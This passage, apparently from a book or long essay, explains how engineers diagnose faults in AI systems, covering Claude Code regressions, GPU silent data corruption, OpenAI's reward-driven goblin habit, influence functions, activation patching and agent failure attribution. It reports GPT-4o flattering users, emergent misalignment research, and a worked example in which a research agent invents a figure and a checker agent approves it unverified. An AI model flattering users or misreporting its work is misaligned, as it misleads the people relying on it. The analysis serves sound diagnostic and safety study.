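The second wave of complaints came from changes to a harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* first describes a deliberate change made on 4 March 2026, when the company lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Long reasoning had made the program appear frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The program had worked as its designers intended, so the fault was in the specification.

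The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model can see why it made its past edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, engineers wanted to delete the older reasoning once, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of this information, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing work saved from previous requests. Anthropic thinks this explains the seemingly unrelated complaint that users were reaching their usage limits too fast.

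Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers used. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had already failed to catch it, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

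Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer, with the related code as context. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the model Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This test covered only one bug, which engineers had already located, so it is weak evidence of how often the tool would find new bugs.

The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the standing instructions that told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers removed the new line on 20 April.

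Removing lines this way is a but-for test, so it can miss a harmful line if another line does the same harm. Anthropic reports that this line, combined with other changes to the instructions, lowered quality.

Users also collected evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Session files like these can show that behaviour has changed, but they can't easily separate the effects of three overlapping changes.

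### Why average scores miss such faults

In both investigations, the company's tests failed to detect what users were reporting. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model succeeds on a proportion *p*<sub>1</sub> of tasks before a change and *p*<sub>2</sub> after it, and engineers test each version on *n* separate tasks. They want no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The usual formula is

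*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The difference is squared, so detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If the normal success rate is 80% and a misrouted request loses 10 points, the numbers are as follows.

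| Loss | Average success rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points on every request | 77% | 2,900 |
| 10 points on 16% of requests | 78.4% | 10,100 |
| 10 points on 0.8% of requests | 79.92% | 3.9 million |
| 10 points, testing only misrouted requests | 70% | 290 |

At first, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, which would have lowered the average score by 0.08 points, too little for any practical test to detect. But comparing 290 misrouted requests with 290 normal ones would have been enough to reveal it. A random sample would need about 36,000 requests to include 290 misrouted ones, so recording which server handled each request would help far more than adding tasks to the test. Testing both versions on the same tasks also usually reduces the number needed, because the tasks are then equally hard for both.

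The engineers would still have to think of grouping requests by server. They could also group them by model, platform, country or hour, and with 20 such comparisons at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm. A large test also doesn't help if it bypasses the software that assigns requests to servers, because none of its requests will go to the wrong server. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

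Success rates can also hide errors that the model corrects. Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token causes a syntax error and the model repairs it two steps later, the task still counts as a success, although the user waits longer.

### Identical prompts and different replies

On most services, even a healthy server can give different replies to the same prompt with the temperature at zero. If two servers reply differently to the same prompt, the difference isn't necessarily an error.

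Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The order of a model's calculations varies mainly because traffic to the server varies, according to research from the company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes in *11th September 2025*. A server processes waiting requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using it, and the code may divide up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A prompt in a batch of four can therefore produce slightly different token scores than it would in a batch of 30. The difference usually doesn't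 affect the reply, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. Many people had assumed that the order varied because a chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, but the research found that a typical pass through a model seldom includes a step that depends on which calculation finishes first.

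*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. According to the post, all outputs matched once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, but this required about 34% more work.

This variation makes faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic's compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a prompt could fail on a busy server and then work when an engineer tried it alone. To repeat the failure, the engineer would need to know the batch size as well as the prompt.

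### One faulty machine among thousands

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs at once. Some GPUs hold different parts of the model, while others hold copies that learn from different data. At the end of each step, the copies combine their results, so every machine must wait for the slowest, and one stopped machine can halt the entire job.

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had an interruption every 2.78 hours on average, or about 466 in total, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of these interruptions to silent data corruption.

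At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, most failures come with an error message, and engineers can usually locate the faulty machine within 2 to 15 minutes. In more than 10% of incidents, the job hangs, slows down or starts producing meaningless numbers without a clear message. Engineers can't tell from the symptom alone whether to suspect the machines or the code. Over one month, in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 hangs to the infrastructure and 5 to the users' code. They traced 21 illegal memory accesses to the infrastructure and 41 to the users' code.

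When a job hangs, one system compares what each machine was doing. In an example with 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15, machines 0 to 11 have finished their calculations and are waiting to combine results. Machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive data, machine 14 is waiting to send some, and machine 15 has stalled in another operation. Machines 12 to 15 together hold one copy of the model. The system removes all four and restarts the job on spare machines without working out which one is faulty.

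In a job with 9,600 GPUs, this approach typically removes six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones. Wan and colleagues accept this waste because about 1,200 machines stand idle during any search, and engineers can make the exact diagnosis after training restarts. After one hang, the system removed six machines and restarted training quickly, but engineers needed several days of tests to establish that two of the six had defective cores.

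Other systems try to identify the faulty machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that maps which operations are waiting for which others, then follows the chain to the ones blocking the whole job. This takes less than five seconds even with 32,000 GPUs. For 2.2% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool could offer only a short list of servers that included the faulty one.

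A slow machine is harder to identify than a stopped one because it makes all the others slow too. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs in which the time per step rose from about 4 seconds to over 200. The monitoring system compared the time each GPU spent computing, excluding time spent waiting, and found two small groups far from the average. Training returned to normal speed after those machines were removed. Engineers can compare machines with one another during training because thousands of them do the same work at the same time, whereas cloud engineers who rank services by their deviation have to compare each service with its own past.

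### Silent errors in training

A chip that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, like core 59 at Facebook, can do wider damage in training. When the machines combine their results, one wrong number affects every copy of the model, and the combined result no longer shows which machine produced the error.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy machine at the same time, using fully repeatable software so that any difference had to come from the hardware. The training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, was nearly identical on every machine, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the faults. But the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one.

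They also took an existing model and trained it further to answer questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they would if the training data were reshuffled. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the final model scored 0% on a test, compared with 90.79% for the healthy machine's model. The same faulty machine produced normal models for other tasks. On two other machines the loss jumped earlier and training recovered, so the harm seems to depend partly on when the error happens.

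Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected this kind of corruption into models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They found that a program could limit the damage by checking each update for signs of corruption and recalculating the latest step when it found any.

Silent errors can easily be mistaken for software bugs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026). In one case, a program crashed on a correct line of code because a chip had produced a wrong value in an earlier step. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have shown up at the same step each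 time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

Standard hardware tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs, because many of the faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic program finds 70% of such faults, but Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that the manufacturer's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed a screening before they entered service, so the screening had probably already removed machines whose faults were easier to detect.

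### Repeating the calculation

When nothing else works, ByteDance's engineers repeat part of the training on small groups of machines. Suppose 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, include one that corrupts data. The engineers first run the job in six groups of consecutive machines, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing each number by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one.

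The method takes two rounds regardless of the number of machines, as long as no group has more machines than there are groups. But it assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault shows up in both rounds. Across 19 large jobs, 1.23% of failures required this method. Retrying resolved 22.70%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.20%.

Some faults are far too rare for two rounds to catch. Zheng and colleagues took each defective GPU and replayed the work during which it was first flagged. Some failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Healthy machines can also produce different results from each other, since a change in the network can alter the order in which numbers are added, as a change in batch size does when a model answers users. Moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

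Zheng and colleagues therefore made training fully repeatable by fixing the order of additions and messages and reusing the same random numbers. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The change in step time is much smaller than Morph's 34%, perhaps because a training team controls its batches but a public service can't control its traffic.

Their system then gives two copies of the model the same data and compares short fingerprints of the results at the points where one part of the model passes its output to the next. The first mismatch identifies a small set of machines, which engineers remove so training can resume. They then replay the failed step on those machines and on healthy ones, comparing every layer of the network until they find the first difference and the GPU responsible. The system has handled 40 incidents, and diagnosis time has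 fallen from days to under an hour.

Checking every operation from the start would make the program take almost eight times as long to run and could hide the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that errors became rarer on two of the defective GPUs when they added detailed checks, and they attribute this to changes in timing. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on one of their machines and suspect that the pauses for checking left the chip less busy.

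Lei and colleagues' system checks for faults without stopping the job. Training programs often calculate a value twice to save memory, and the system compares the two results. It also uses checksums to flag suspicious calculations, which it repeats when a GPU would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. At this rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two while training its Gemini models. The true rate may be higher, because the system checks only a sample of some calculations.

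In one incident, the wrong numbers formed a regular pattern in the output. Lei and colleagues added an instruction to report which part of the chip had produced them, and found that they always came from execution unit 94. The unit gave wrong answers only when it used its matrix multiplication circuits.

A mismatch can come from a software bug rather than a defective chip. One alarm in the same system came from the training software, which had read invalid data and written outside its own memory. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fingerprint checks that found a defective GPU whose machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, where the numbers were smaller. The same checks exposed several bugs in the training code, including some that had let copies of the model diverge.

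## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training and its weights

The faults Anthropic found in 2025 and 2026 were in serving code and in a harness, so its engineers could repair them without changing Claude's weights. OpenAI's models, by contrast, learned in training to talk about goblins, so every copy of the model had the habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for the source.

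### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. The figures showed roughly when the habit had grown, but not why.

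The words became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had standing instructions to be playful. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as the average reply without that setting. The instructions could account for part of this, but the words were becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying their use.

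These models go through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Because both answers were to the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks being more likely to produce both goblins and high scores. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores.

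The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not explain the mentions of goblins in other replies. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred to replies written without the instructions. OpenAI also says that reusing some of a model's answers as examples for later training could have strengthened the habit, because the next model learns to imitate a tic that a reward once favoured. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

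OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI had to rely on an added instruction that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons or any other creature that is not clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

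OpenAI traced the habit to the reward entirely by comparing records, which shows only a correlation. It intervened only when it made repairs, and these are weak tests of the explanation. Withdrawing the personality reduced the mentions, but it would have done so whether they came from the reward or from the playful instructions. The habit's return in GPT-5.5 shows that the instructions were not necessary for it, although nobody planned this as an experiment. Removing the reward and filtering the data changed two things at once, and OpenAI reports no results from a model trained afterwards. A direct but-for test would be to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins. I think OpenAI's explanation is probably right, because all the comparisons support it, but it has not passed such a test.

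### The flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI could say less about the cause of an earlier fault. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

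OpenAI restored the previous version within days. This intervention confirmed that the fault came with the update, but not which part of the update was responsible. To separate the effects of the three changes, engineers would have to train and test eight versions, one for each combination. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, as we would expect if the flattery appeared only when changes were combined. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, so one change could have caused it alone without anyone measuring it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests and the trial users' reactions were good.

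### Removing an example from the training data

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because it knew which word to look for. For most unwanted answers, nobody knows what kind of training examples caused them. Training-data attribution tries to find these examples by scoring each training example on how much it contributed to a particular output.

The obvious method is a but-for test, in which engineers remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output changes. Testing each of five million examples this way would take five million training runs. The results would also be hard to interpret, because two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the data in a different order.

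Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as follows, with *z* for a training example and *q* for the output to be explained:

Influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the trained model's loss on a piece of text. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss on *z* would change if that weight changed. ∇*L*(*q*) is the same list for the output *q*. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly those rates change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, converts the push that an example gives the weights into the distance they move. The symbol ⊤ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the influence is positive, removing *z* would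 make the model worse at producing *q*. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on *q*.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, which it gives as the answer when a customer asks how many days the refund period lasts. Its loss on an example with the answer *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)², so the gradient is *w* − *x* and *H* is 1. If 99 examples give 30 and one stale example gives 60, training sets *w* to the average, 30.3. To find what pushed the model towards 60, we take "60" as *q*. Its gradient is 30.3 − 60 = −29.7, and the stale example has the same gradient. The stale example's influence is therefore (−29.7) × (−29.7), or about 882. Dividing by the 100 examples, we predict that removing it should raise the loss on "60" by 8.82. Retraining without it lowers *w* to 30 and raises the loss by 8.96. The influence of an example that gives 30 is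 0.3 × (−29.7), or about −8.9, which is negative because the example pulled the model away from 60.

The estimate is good here because one example in 100 makes little difference. With three correct examples and one stale one, the formula predicts a rise of 127, but retraining gives 197. The formula extends a straight line from the present weights, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

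In a real model, *H* is too large to compute. For a model with 125 million weights, which is small for a language model, *H* would have about 16 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method leaves *H* out and compares the gradients directly. K-FAC, a more careful method, approximates *H* layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a true minimum, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that this is rarely true of neural networks.

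### How well the estimates match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested such estimates by retraining models repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data. They measured how well each method predicted the order of the results, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On an image classifier, existing methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, they did no better than guessing.

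MAGIC, their own method, scored 0.96 and 0.97. It fixes all the randomness in training, then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the output responds to each example. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and has to be repeated in full for each new output. Older methods need more computation for a single output, but the amount hardly grows with the number of outputs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC to handle many outputs at once.

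These scores don't mean that engineers can trace any behaviour to its source. MAGIC became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, for the same reason that the one-weight estimate failed with four examples. Their Gemma test covered only instruction tuning, a short stage after the main training. They also removed examples at random, whereas an engineer would want to remove the suspicious ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites findings that influence functions are fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

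Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the examples with high scores are related to the behaviour. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern, such as the one in "the boy hurt himself". They then trained one small model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model preferred correct sentences of this kind to incorrect ones, it must have learnt the pattern from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those near the top.

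For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For "himself" and similar words, at most 30% did, although a plain search for matching words found the pattern every time. Many of the other high-ranked examples were still relevant, because a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy".

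Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with sentences that mentioned just one of them if that name was fairly rare. A model trained on the full text of Wikipedia had learnt 20.5% of the facts that its data supported, and removing these sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Some answers improved. Without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, for example, a model could correctly choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. Even among the facts that the model lost after the removal, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned only one. A model may therefore learn a fact from many sentences that don't state it, in which case the fact can't be traced to a single example.

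Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by training a language model with four billion weights on documents about made-up functions, so that only those documents could have taught it the answers. A method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when one document described each function, but when 50 did, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in its top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, were 70% and 45%.

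Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is usually in a few words, and that averaging over the whole document obscures it. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that word. If the model has learnt a fact so well that it gives a word a probability of 0.99, that word gets a fiftieth of the weight of a word at 0.5. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents that the methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

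If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even a method that predicted the results of retraining perfectly would give each document a low score. The but-for test failed in the same way when the shop's database and its standing instructions both contained the old refund limit. Engineers have to remove the documents as a group, as OpenAI did when it filtered out creature words.

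### Activation patching

Engineers use training-data attribution to look for the training examples that led a model to learn a behaviour. To test which part of the network produces the behaviour when the model runs, they can use activation patching, which means copying the internal state of one part from one run into another and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose the prompt contains the correct refund policy and the shop's model answers "30". This is the clean run. For the corrupted run, the engineers change the policy in the prompt to 60 days, and the model answers "60". In each run, they subtract the model's score for "60" from its score for "30", which gives 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one. They then repeat the corrupted run, but replace the internal state of one chosen part of the model with that part's state from the clean run. The difference is now 2.5.

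*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends dividing the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A result of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a result of 1 would mean that it restored the clean score completely. This patch restored three quarters of the difference, and since 2.5 is above zero, the model answers "30" again. The results for different parts don't have to add up to 1, and a second part might also score 0.75, so this result doesn't mean that the part is responsible for three quarters of the difference.

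A patch can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about the insides of networks, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. One is that the patch doesn't activate a path that was dormant in the original run, and another is that the chosen parts include every path the information could have taken.

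### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose two parts of the network, A and B, each read the refund limit from the prompt, and a later part outputs "30" if either of them supplies it. If an engineer corrupts only one of them in a working run, the output doesn't change, because the other still supplies the right figure. After testing each part this way, the engineer could easily conclude that neither is responsible for the answer, although together they produce it.

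*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares this arrangement with one in which the later part needs both A and B. The results depend on whether one damages a working run or repairs a failing one.

| Test | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in a clean run | Still works | Fails |
| Corrupt A and B in a clean run | Fails | Fails |
| Restore A in a corrupted run | Works again | Still fails |
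| Restore A and B in a corrupted run | Works again | Works again |

Restoring parts one at a time finds parts A and B if either is enough to produce the behaviour, and corrupting them one at a time finds them if both are needed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that restoring shows which parts are sufficient and corrupting shows which are necessary. An engineer who doesn't know in advance which arrangement the network has needs to do both. If the network contains a mixture of the two arrangements, the engineer may also need to test groups of parts.

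Real networks contain such spares. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes earlier findings of backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job, and of later layers that compensate for a disabled layer. This is masking inside the network, though it differs slightly from the case of A and B because a backup head may contribute little until the main one stops, like the shop's stale database while the store of recent replies was answering customers. Halpern's remedy also works here, since researchers can hold the backup at its state in the original run and then disable the main head.

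### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to its representation of the name, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, did most to bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers look up facts about a subject, and they changed the weights of one such layer so that the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome.

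In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether the successful edit confirmed that tracing had found where the model stored the fact. They could often change a fact just as well by editing layers where tracing had shown little effect. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the tracing results for a fact were almost no help in choosing the best one.

These were small models by current standards, but the distinction is general. Restoring a state shows that information about the fact passes through that point. Editing works at any point from which one can override the rest of the network. OpenAI used a line in the prompt to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, though the habit had not started in the prompt. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of where a fault began, and an engineer who only wants to repair the fault may not need to locate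 it inside the network.

### Attribution graphs and internal features

A large model has far too many parts to test them all by patching. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, help researchers choose which to test. Researchers first train a second network to imitate the calculations in the model's layers using features, units that each respond to something recognisable, such as references to Texas. The graph for a single prompt shows its words, the active features and the output, with lines for how much each contributed to the next.

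In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". Because the graph describes the imitation of the model, the researchers tested it on the model itself. They replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

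Researchers have also used features to trace unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes models that gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions after training on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code. The researchers compared the features active before and after this training. One feature that had become more active normally responded to text involving morally dubious characters. Increasing it in the original model produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the retrained model made them less frequent. Because the researchers intervened in both directions, this is better evidence than OpenAI had for the goblins. However, they had chosen the harmful examples themselves, so they never had to search for the source in the training data.

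Features might also help with that search. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kowal and colleagues in which influence scores based on the ordinary loss picked out examples on the general subject of the output. Scores based on an internal concept led more directly to examples with the trait the researchers were looking for. Other researchers train probes on internal states to identify the step at which an agent fails.

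### Several explanations for one network

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". It then removed 18 neurons it had found with an attribution graph, and the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. The experiment shows that the group affects the answer. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

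Yavuz used smaller models from three families and questions that take two steps, such as from The Lion King to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question he selected 12 neurons and copied in their states from the first step alone. This made the model favour the first step's answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so he tested them all. For the Lion King question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer, judging by the model's scores. He did not check these groups by having the model write out its answer.

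In another experiment, he selected 12 neurons in a model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had for other capitals, nothing changed, because their values hardly varied from one question to the next. The neurons supplied something that every answer depended on, and they had no detectable connection with any particular capital. Similarly, cutting the power to a database would stop the shop's assistant from giving the refund limit, even though the power supply doesn't contain it. An experimenter who only sets neurons to zero can't tell whether they hold a particular fact or supply something that every answer needs.

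Yavuz's study has a single author and used small models, but a stricter test on much smaller networks had already given a similar result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activity of its neurons.

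None of the networks had only one explanation of this kind. Larger networks had more, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few connections in common can both preserve a language model's accuracy on a task. The proof assumes that the model already contains two such sets of connections with nearly equal contributions to the output, and it does not show how common this redundancy is. One circuit can also seem to explain several behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that one method found for different tasks in the Gemma-2 models. The circuits for any two tasks shared most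 of their components, and those for a logic task and a grammar task were identical. If the same components turn up for every behaviour, finding them does little to explain a particular failure. The overlap in single neurons was at most 12%, so part of the problem may be that the components were too large.

The result can also depend on the investigator's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers must make when looking for a circuit, all within defensible limits, and found different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The paper focuses on explanations that companies file with regulators, where perhaps nobody will ask what other choices would have produced.

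Méloux and colleagues suggest that it need not matter if a behaviour has several explanations, provided each one lets people predict or change it. That seems right for an engineer who wants the shop's model to stop answering "60" and can test the repair on enough questions. It is not enough for someone who has to promise that a model can no longer do something harmful. Disabling one group of neurons may stop the behaviour in every test, but if a second group can also produce it, an untested prompt may bring it back.

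## Finding the step at which AI agents went wrong

Activation patching and attribution graphs help engineers study how a model produces one answer, but an AI agent calls a model many times to complete one task. At each step, the harness sends the model the task and the results so far, the model chooses an action such as opening a web page, and the harness carries it out. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles take turns. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible when such a run fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

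### Two definitions of the step responsible

Suppose the shop's manager asks a team of agents how long a rival shop's refund period is. The rival's website gives 30 days.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the rival's refund period |
| 2 | Researcher | Fails to open the web page and reports an invented figure, "45 days" |
| 3 | Writer | Puts "45 days" in a draft report |
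| 4 | Checker | Approves the draft without comparing the figure with the website, which is the checker's job |
| 5 | Writer | Formats the report |
| 6 | Planner | Sends the report to the manager |

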